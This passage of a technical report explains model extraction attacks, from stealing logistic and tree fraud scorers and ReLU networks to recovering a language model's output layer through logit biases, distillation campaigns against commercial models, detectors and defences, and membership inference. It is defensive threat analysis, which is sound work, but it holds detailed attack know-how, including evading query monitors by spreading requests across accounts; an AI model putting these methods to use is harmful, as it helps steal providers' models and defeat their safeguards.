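An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for the points where the rounded answer changes. With *x*₁ = 0, the answer drops from 0.3 to 0.2 at *x*₂ = 0.033, where the true score is 0.25, and from 0.1 to 0.0 at *x*₂ = 0.648, where the true score is 0.05. Between those points, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) falls by 1.846 over a distance of 0.615, which gives *w*₂ = −3 again. The attacker can find each point to within 0.001 in about 10 queries by halving the search range each time. Rounding therefore raises the number of queries needed from three to a few dozen.

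An API that returns only labels leaks almost as much. Suppose the marketplace declines any payment that scores above 0.5, so the boundary is the line 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ = 1. The attacker finds that the decision changes at *x*₁ = 0.5 when *x*₂ = 0, and at *x*₁ = 0.8 when *x*₂ = 0.2, and these two points determine the line. The attacker can't tell the weights (2, −3, −1) from (4, −6, −2), which give different scores but identical decisions, but needs only the decisions.

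Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 827 label-only queries to match a two-class logistic model on more than 99% of inputs, about 20 times as many as when the API returned scores. Models with more features take more queries to extract.

### Following the branches of a decision tree

Many fraud scorers use decision trees, which apply a series of tests to a payment and give the same score to every payment that reaches the same "leaf". A tree has no smooth curve to solve for, so Tramèr and colleagues devised a *path-finding* attack, which uses each distinct score to identify a leaf.

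Suppose a tree gives 0.04 to every payment up to €200. Above €200, it gives 0.91 to accounts less than 30 days old and 0.22 to older ones. The attacker would proceed like this:

1. Query a €50 payment from a 10-day-old account. The answer is 0.04.
2. Change only the age, to 400 days. The answer is still 0.04, so age doesn't matter at €50.
3. Change only the amount, to €1,000. The answer is 0.91, so the tree splits on amount somewhere in between. About 10 more queries find the €200 limit.
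4. At €1,000, change the age to 400 days. The answer is 0.22, and about nine more queries find the 30-day limit.

The attack can miss a split if two leaves share a score. One tree in the study had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct scores, and the copy matched its output on 92.45% of test records. The copy became perfect when the API also accepted queries with some fields left blank, because the responses then revealed the tree's internal branches. Allowing blank fields usually reduced the number of queries. Copying a tree with 318 leaves took 101,057 complete queries, or 29,609 with blanks allowed.

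Commercial scorers often combine hundreds of trees, so each score reflects many leaves. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such ensembles would resist extraction better but didn't test this.

### When the owner explains a refusal

A *counterfactual explanation* describes to a customer what would have changed the decision, for example "we would have approved this payment if the account had been older". It also lets an attacker find a point on the model's decision boundary with one query.

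In the two-feature model, a payment at (1, 0) scores 0.7311 and the marketplace declines it. The smallest change that would reverse the decision moves the payment to (0.846, 0.231). That move, −0.154 and +0.231, is proportional to the weights 2 and −3 with their signs reversed. A single explanation that reports this change therefore reveals a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction, information that took about 20 label-only queries before.

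*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses explanations of this kind to rebuild decision trees and tree ensembles exactly, with fewer queries than earlier attacks. This is evidence against relying on an ensemble's complexity to protect it. The attack assumes that each explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the model's decision, so vaguer advice would leak less. The marketplace doesn't need to explain fraud refusals in such detail, but if it starts to offer credit, it may want to tell customers what they could change. Its threat map should then treat the explanation as a separate interface.

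### What a copy of the fraud scorer would cost

The earlier row for the fraud scorer uses an assumed value of €12,000 for a thief's copy and an assumed cost of €10 per query. The query counts that Tramèr and colleagues report can replace the row's invented counts of 500 and 5,000. The last column divides the gain by the cost.

| Type of scorer | Thief sees | Queries | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
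| Logistic regression | Score | 41 | €410 | 29 |
| Logistic regression | Decision | 827 | €8,270 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree, 26 leaves | Score | 1,722 | €17,220 | 0.7 |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | Score | 5,410 | €54,100 | 0.2 |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | Decision | 108,200 | €1,082,000 | 0.01 |

The type of model matters at least as much as the form of the API's answer. The query counts come from attackers who could submit any input values. A real attacker can't set an account's age to 400 days, so could need more queries. But a real attacker may also accept a less accurate copy, which could take fewer queries; the copies counted here agreed with the originals on at least 99% of inputs. Under the rating rule, even the first row stays at medium unless the reviewer knows of a case outside research.

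A business customer with direct access to the scorer might pay a fraction of a cent per query instead of €10. Every ratio in the table would then be far above 5, so an owner who sells fraud scores to other shops needs a separate entry for that interface.

### Training a substitute

Large image models have too many parameters for equation solving, so attackers train a copy on the original's answers. The best-known method is Knockoff Nets, which *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes in detail:

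1. Take a large collection of public photographs, which need not show anything the target was built to recognise.
2. Send a sample of them to the API and record the full list of class probabilities for each.
3. Take a public network that somebody else has already trained on ordinary photographs, and train it further until it reproduces those answers.

The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. Even unrelated images can be useful. If a weapons classifier gives a picture of a dog 3% "knife" and 1% "gun", the attacker can learn from those scores how the model treats the shapes in the picture. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the method worked well across different architectures as long as both the original and the copy started from pre-trained networks.

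An attacker with no suitable photographs can train a second network to generate queries. According to *D-ADD* (2025), some of these generators produce images on which the target is very confident, and others produce images on which the target and the partly trained copy disagree. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

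Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries by also training the copy on photographs they never sent to the target. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained this way reached 87.98% accuracy with 250 of the target's answers and 93.29% with 4,000. A copy trained only on 4,000 answers reached 86.51%, and the target itself had 95.75%. However, their attacker had the target's training photographs without the labels, which an outsider rarely has.

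Their largest test is a better guide to production models. The target was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram photographs, with 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The attacker sent it about 130,000 ImageNet pictures and produced a copy with 64.5% accuracy. Training the same way on ImageNet's public labels, without the target, gave 62.5%. Querying the target therefore added two percentage points, and the copy was almost 20 points less accurate than the original.

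That copy would be too poor for a rival who wanted the original's quality, but it might still be useful to a seller who only needs a model to practise transfer attacks on. The marketplace's sellers would see refusals instead of probabilities, so their copies would probably be even worse for the same number of uploads.

### Recovering a neural network from its kinks

A more exact attack works on networks built from ReLU neurons, which are very common. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, *v*), where *v* is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If an attacker moves the input along a straight line, the network's output follows straight segments joined at kinks, where one neuron switches on or off.

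Suppose an attacker is looking for the kink, the point where the slope changes, in a network with a single neuron, *f*(*x*) = 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 1). The attacker measures the output and slope at two points. At *x* = 0 both are zero, and at *x* = 1 the output is 3 and the slope is 6. The straight lines through these points with those slopes meet at *x* = 0.5, so the attacker queries the network there. If the output matches the lines' height where they meet, the interval probably contains exactly one kink. If not, it contains more, and the attacker divides the interval and tries again.

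With several inputs, the attacker measures how much the slope changes at the kink in each input's direction. These changes are proportional to the neuron's weights, so dividing one change by another gives the ratio of the corresponding weights. The attacker doesn't need to distinguish 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 1) from 6 · max(0, *x* − 0.5) because they are the same function. The attacker then works out which side of each kink the neuron is active on, a step called sign recovery, and solves for the final layer with linear equations.

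Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one hidden layer. Copying a network with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on only two of 10,000 test images. The API had to return raw scores to 64-bit precision.

Deeper networks are harder to extract because kinks from all the layers appear together and small errors in one layer grow in the next. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treated the problem like breaking a cipher, recovering one layer at a time. For several years, nobody could get past about the third layer in practice. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported a successful attack on a network with 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed in their experiments that the attacker already knew the size of every weight.

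In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) ran the complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

### Exact copies from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but the boundary between two classes is also made of flat pieces, which meet at a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. In 2025, Carlini, Shamir and colleagues published a method that follows these bends in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of exponentially.

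Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in the claim that hard-label extraction takes polynomial time. A single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, and finding an input that turns it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed recovering such a neuron's weights from the next layer instead.

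The 2025 method also relied on a slow procedure for recovering signs, which its inventors had tested on trained networks only with access to the networks' internals. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposed a more accurate replacement, and Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, found one that needs no extra queries. They used it to run what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks of this type. They recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98.4% of random inputs. Agreement could differ on real photographs, which might activate some of the missing neurons.

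The query counts show how far these attacks are from production systems:

| Target | Parameters | Attacker sees | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 20 neurons | 2,225 | Probabilities | 11,125 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| One hidden layer | 100,000 | 64-bit raw scores | 1.2 million | Jagielski and colleagues |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | about 13,500 | Label | 5.3 billion | Ito and colleagues |
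| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | about 14,100 | Label | 106 billion | Ito and colleagues |

At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per query, the last attack would cost about $10.6 million. The target network sorts small pictures into ten classes and can be trained on a laptop. The Instagram classifier has almost 14,000 times as many parameters and a more complicated structure.

The exact attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, while a real image API accepts only valid images. For now, a reviewer can rate the risk of exact recovery as low for a large image classifier. The rating needs regular review, because the label-only attack went from theory to a working demonstration in about two years.

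### Copying a recommender without its data

A ranker's output contains more information than a single label. A shopping page that lists ten products from a catalogue of 10,000 shows the order of those ten and that each ranked above the other 9,990. That gives 99,945 pairwise comparisons from one page, though many of them are of little use to the attacker.

Yue and colleagues, in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), copied recommenders that predict a shopper's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. Their attacker had no real shopping histories and generated artificial ones with a limited number of queries. A simple way to do this is to start with a random product, ask for recommendations, add one of them to the history and repeat. The histories then resemble the model's usual inputs because the added products come from its own recommendations.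 The attacker trains a copy to reproduce the recommended lists.

The researchers then used the copy to design attacks on the original, by altering real users' histories and by adding fake users. This makes the poisoning attacks on rankers more realistic, since several were designed for an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Later attacks cited in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) work from a few examples or use a large language model.

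The marketplace's ranker would be harder for a seller to copy than a recommender with an open API, because the seller has to build a fake history by browsing rather than submit one in a single request. Advertisements and stock limits may also affect what the page shows, and the fake browsing may change the ranker itself.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

**Rounding and hiding scores.** Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked much better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding to three or four places did much more to protect most of their classification trees, because more leaves then had the same score. Jagielski and colleagues found that returning only the five most likely classes made little difference to a substitute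 model.

Rounding the output breaks the original attack on kinks, which depends on tiny differences in that output. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later attack by Noman and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring slopes over longer distances.

**Noise.** If the API adds new random noise to each answer, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. With a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 100 answers reduces the error to 0.005, which gives *b* to within about 0.025 in the two-feature model. The owner can prevent this by always returning the same noisy answer to the same input, but the attacker can then query many slightly different inputs and fit one model to all the answers. The noise also causes more wrong decisions on legitimate payments near the threshold.

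**Training the model to resist extraction.** TraintoDefend, published in 2025, trains pairs of neurons to have similar weights, so that they switch at nearly the same point and are hard to tell apart. In its designers' tests, existing attacks had not succeeded after 48 hours. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons still switched at separate points, and that the old attack had failed because it grouped measurements from different neurons together. When they changed only the grouping rule, recovery of the protected layer's weights, up to sign and scale, rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks they tested. These networks were small, returned raw scores and had no query limits, so the result is not evidence against limiting queries.

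**Query monitoring.** The *PRADA* detector (2018) measures how far each new query is from the same client's earlier ones. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary users, but an attack that builds each query by adjusting earlier ones produces a different pattern. Jagielski and colleagues note that attacks using a fixed set of natural images bypass detection based on query patterns. An attacker can also spread 10,000 queries over 50 accounts, so that each sends only 200. Monitoring still helps if it links accounts by device or payment card, which the marketplace probably already does to detect fraud.

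A model's owner can watermark it by training it to give unusual answers to a set of secret inputs. If a suspected copy gives the same answers, it probably came from the original. But if the attacker never sends those inputs to the API, the copy may not learn the unusual answers.

A fingerprint instead uses inputs near the model's existing decision boundary, where independently trained models tend to disagree. Suppose unrelated models match the original on 40 of 100 such inputs and a copy matches on 67, about the rate Jagielski and colleagues found for adversarial pictures. That gap is too large to be chance. But if the copier retrains the copy until it matches on only 50, about 3% of unrelated models would match at least as often by chance, so the result would be weak evidence in a lawsuit.

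Both methods require the owner to query the copy. They may help against a rival who sells a stolen classifier to the public, but they won't catch a thief who keeps a copied fraud scorer on a private computer.

The fraud scorer's most dependable defences are still that it returns only labels and that each query is expensive or difficult to make. The owner of an image API has to create similar barriers through fees, account checks and daily limits.

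### Measuring the fidelity of a copy

Agreement can mislead in the same way as accuracy when fraud is rare. A "copy" that approved every payment would agree with the fraud scorer in the one-million-payment example 99.4% of the time and be worthless to a thief. The following procedure avoids this and makes different defences comparable:

1. **Fix the interface and the budget.** Give the tester exactly what a real attacker would see, and set limits such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Repeated and failed queries count.
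2. **Separate the data.** *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses 60% of each dataset to train the original, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% for the final comparison. An owner whose model is already trained can divide newer data between the last two.
3. **Try every attack that fits.** This means equation solving for logistic models, path-finding for trees and substitute training for everything. Train each substitute at least five times with different random choices and report the range.
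4. **Train a baseline without the API.** Use the attacker's own data and labels. Only the improvement over this baseline comes from the leak.
5. **Compare answers on several kinds of input.** Use held-out real cases, cases near the decision threshold and random inputs. For a fraud scorer, report agreement on flagged and approved payments separately. For a ranker, report how many of the top ten products match and whether they are in the same order. With 1,000 test cases and 95% agreement, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points.
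6. **Use the copy.** Design evasions on it and record how many work on the original. A copy with 85% agreement may be good enough for a thief.
7. **Turn on the defence and let the tester adapt.** Keep the budget the same, tell the tester how the defence works, and record how many honest users get a worse answer because of it.

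## Extracting a language model through its API

The exact attacks on small networks don't work on a large language model, because it has billions of parameters and takes in words instead of freely adjustable numbers. But an attacker can still use its API to calculate the model's last layer, or to train a different model to imitate its behaviour.

### Five words and two hidden numbers

A language model's last step is a multiplication. After processing the prompt, the model has a list of numbers called the hidden vector, *g*. It multiplies this by a table of weights *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one logit per token:

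*z* = *W* · *g*

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. The open model LLaMA 65B, for example, has 32,000 logits, one for each possible token, but only 8,192 numbers in its hidden vector. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to recover the last layer.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of five words and a hidden size of two. Its hidden vectors for three prompts are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

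| Word | Secret weights | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| parcel | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| sorry | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| today | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| hello | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Each entry in column C is twice the A entry minus the B entry. For "today", this gives 2 × 3 − (−1) = 7. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here it is two, which is the hidden size.

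Real answers contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture. The attacker uses *singular value decomposition*, which splits the table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. The strengths in the toy table are 10.3, 7.5 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a small number, so the attacker counts only the strengths before the sharp drop.

On the open model Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden size of 2,048, the count stopped growing after slightly more than 2,048 prompts. The estimate was off by at most one for five of the six open models tested. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

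The decomposition also gives the attacker the weights *W*, but multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, where *h* is the hidden size. In columns A and B, "sorry" has the pair (3, 4), although its true weights are (1, 1). A model with weights (3, 4) for "sorry" and hidden vectors (1, 0) for prompt A and (0, 1) for prompt B would give the same answers, so no number of queries can distinguish the two models.

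*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows down the unknown matrix. The model's final normalisation step puts all hidden vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid reduces the matrix to a rotation or reflection.

### What the output layer cost to steal

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to steer the model towards certain words.

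Suppose the toy model's API shows only the top two words. For prompt B these are "hello" (5) and "sorry" (4). The attacker adds 10 to the logit of "today", raising it from −1 to 9 and putting it in the top two. The log-probability of "today" is now 4 higher than that of "hello". Subtracting the added 10 gives −6, the true gap between their logits. The attacker needs only these gaps, and an API that shows five tokens reveals four gaps per query.

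With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

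OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. To keep the weights secure, the researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

The output layer contains a small part of a model's weights. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the output layer, though the hidden size gives a hint of the model's total size. Their result matters mainly because no one had previously extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed commercial language model.

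OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't specify what each company changed, but it lists several options: removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or rejecting requests for log-probabilities that also set a bias. Rejecting these requests makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't stop it, because an attacker can still adjust biases until the model outputs a different word.

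The marketplace's support chat returns only text and accepts no logit biases, so a reviewer can rate output-layer recovery low under the first step of the rating rule and record those two facts.

### Copying behaviour

Distilling a language model resembles training a substitute for a classifier. The copier sends prompts that exercise the skills it wants to the original model, the "teacher", and trains a model of its own, the "student", on the replies. Training minimises

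−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's reply, and *p* is the student's probability for it, so the student learns to make the teacher's replies more probable. A copier can also ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and use the grades as a reward signal for further training.

Much distillation is authorised. Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller open versions, and OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), says that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher model's outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training.

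Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they reply. Providers often hide the trace and show customers a summary. Suppose a shopper bought three €20 items at 10% off and returns two. The support assistant's final answer is "€36". A student model trained only on this answer has to infer the rule behind it. A trace that includes "two items at €20 is €40, less 10% is €36" gives the student each step to imitate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces to users.

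### What exact traces added in OpenAI's study

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test of how much a teacher's hidden reasoning traces help a student model. The company trained two versions of the same pre-trained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the exact reasoning traces, while the other learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees.

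After this supervised training, the student with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then gave both students some reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with exact traces then stayed ahead only when allowed the most computation tested for answering. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better. This may be because the student with exact traces had copied the teacher's long way of working and needed more computation to finish.

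OpenAI concludes that protecting traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The study supports this conclusion for a copier with a large budget, but it gives little reason to think that hiding traces stops distillation. Both student models learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures only what exact traces add to the visible text.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign while it was under way. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

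Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the US Senate, also covers distillation. According to Just Security, Google's threat-intelligence team documented similar attempts against Gemini and an increase over the previous year.

The later reports concern hidden reasoning more directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in early July to obtain its models' reasoning. The operators manipulated interactions with the models but did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI linked 15,000 users to related activity and says it had fully disrupted that activity by 28 July.

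Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* also covers a September report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests on to Claude. The companies' figures work out as follows:

| Report | Accused | Scale claimed | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | About 670 |
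| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days, 5,380 accounts | About 56 |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster | 16,000 extraction requests in two days, over 4,000 users | About 4 |

The scale and attribution are the companies' own claims. Anthropic says it identified the firms with high confidence from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners, but outsiders can't inspect most of this. OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group and did not disclose how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it benefits if they appear serious.

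Outside researchers found weaknesses that exposed the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI confirmed the ones reported to it. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks. Their work shows that extraction was possible in July, but not who was doing the extracting or how much any rival's model gained.

Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. The denial predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's September reports, so it doesn't address their specific claims. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has rejected the US accusations and threatened countermeasures. The article also mentions the common objection that US companies trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles.

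Lawyers have questioned whether extraction should be called "theft". The Institute for Law & AI considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law, and argues that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a service's terms. It considers the use of false identities and other ways around access controls the more serious legal question.

### Why limits on each account fail

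If Anthropic had limited each account to 500 exchanges, the February campaigns would have needed 32,000 accounts instead of 24,000, which would hardly have stopped them. According to Anthropic, one proxy service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced banned ones, and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. OpenAI's July figures show an average of four requests per account in two days, which looks normal.

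Tom's Hardware reports that copiers can also buy records of conversations that other people had with a model through legitimate accounts. Limits on a copier's own accounts cannot prevent this.

Limits can work better when the attacker has less to gain. In an invented example, a rival wants 50,000 replies from the marketplace's support assistant, which would save the rival €10,000 in writing training examples. Each exchange costs 2 cents, and each account allows 100 exchanges. With 500 accounts at €5 each, the total cost is €3,500 and the ratio of gain to cost is 2.9, which is medium. If the marketplace opened the chat only to people who had bought something, and this raised the price of an account to €20, the total cost would be €11,000 and the ratio 0.9, which is low.

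A large provider has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic looks for many repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, along with signs of coordination such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a way to do this without any examples of attacks. The detector converts each query into an embedding and compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with past traffic that the owner believes is honest. Its score, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

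average similarity within the new window + average similarity within the old traffic − 2 × average similarity between them

If both sets come from the same kinds of customer, all three averages are about equal, say 0.5, and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0. If the new queries resemble one another more (0.6) and resemble the old queries less (0.4), the score rises to 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3. The owner sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest traffic with each other.

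The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest windows. It caught 59.0% of windows in which attackers sent 5% of the queries, 93.7% at a 10% share, and all of them at 25% or more. An adapted version of PRADA, an older detector based on distances between queries, caught 18.9% at a 5% share and wrongly flagged 7.3% of honest windows.

The detector would probably perform worse in real use than in these tests. The attack queries came from older extraction methods and covered subjects such as medicine or Wikipedia text, while much of the "honest" traffic came from standard research datasets. A provider's real traffic is far more varied. Each alarm also covers a whole window of queries, so someone still has to identify the accounts that caused it. A service with 100 million queries a day would have about 67,000 windows, and a 0.3% false-alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms a day to investigate.

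### How well the new protections work

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the reasoning data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Anthropic also said the Chinese company Z.ai had tried to distil Claude. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

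The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and deters repeated attempts with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own platform, without an independent audit. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have become better at hiding. Distillers may also have moved to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

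OpenAI measured its defences with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses, using six different attacking models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives both results:

| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
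| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A low attack success rate is a better defense against distillation than against jailbreaks, because a distiller needs a great many traces, while a single successful jailbreak may be enough for an attacker. If these rates applied to every attempt, collecting a million traces from earlier requests would have taken 1.9 million attempts before the update and would take 500 million now. But an average over many attacks can hide one that works nearly every time, and a distiller who found that attack would use only that one.

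### What customers pay for the protection

Hidden reasoning makes a model harder to supervise. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, software developer O'Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for reasoning they can't see and need it to trace what automated systems are doing. He accepts that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it often shows the first sign that a process is going wrong. If the marketplace's assistant started issuing odd refunds, an investigator with only a summary of its reasoning might take longer to find out why.

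Some customers also have to change their software. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on certain models, the API now returns an error if a customer edits earlier parts of a conversation and sends it back with the model's hidden reasoning. Many programs do this for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long chat or changing the available tools halfway through. Customers can choose to drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model may then use significantly more tokens. The rule covers everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for several other models it covers only API accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic says conversations that follow the rule can be faster and cheaper because the API can reuse more of its earlier work.

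The filters also block legitimate requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a service with 100 million requests a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the customer gets no answer, according to Clubic. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but innocent customers pay it too. Anthropic has also borne costs, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens' worth of traffic.

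### Tests that outsiders have yet to publish

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic aren't comparable, because one company reports the success rate of test attacks and the other reports a fall in the amount of data taken. An independent team could run the same adaptive attacks against several providers, with the same number of tries, and report the best single attack as well as the average.

With the provider's consent, an outside team could test detection across accounts by running a practice extraction campaign through several hundred of them. The team would mix the campaign with ordinary work and not tell the monitoring staff when it started. It would then measure the share of accounts the provider found and the number of exchanges the team had collected by that point. This would show how much extraction the provider misses, which the provider's own records can't show.

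False positives also need an outside check, because a provider that decides which blocked requests were legitimate may count some honest customers as attackers. A panel of consenting customers could submit known legitimate work, including long conversations that their software edits, and record every refusal and charge.

The hardest question is how much a student model gains from the outputs that still get through. As with a copied classifier, a team would need a baseline. It would train one student on the collected outputs and an identical one on public data only, then compare them at several computing budgets. Without such a comparison, the figure of 16 million exchanges measures only effort, and nobody outside the accused companies can say how much of their models' ability came from Claude.

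## Testing for membership inference

An attacker who can query a model may also be able to use membership inference to learn whose records it was trained on. The attack exploits a model's tendency to give more confident answers on its training examples than on similar records it has never processed.

### The membership game

Researchers define the test as a game between the model's owner and an attacker:

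1. The owner draws a training set at random from a larger pool of records and trains a model on it.
2. The owner tosses a coin. On heads, the owner picks a record from inside the training set, and on tails, one from outside it.
3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label, queries the model, and says "in" or "out".

An attacker who guesses at random whether a record was in the training data will be right half the time. If the training records and the other records come from the same pool, any success beyond that must come from the model.

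In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. But some records are easy for any model. For example, a fraud scorer will confidently approve a €30 payment from a ten-year-old account whether or not it was trained on that payment.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced *shadow models*, which an attacker trains on data similar to the target model's to learn how outputs differ between records inside and outside a training set. They attacked classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using data that included hospital discharge records.

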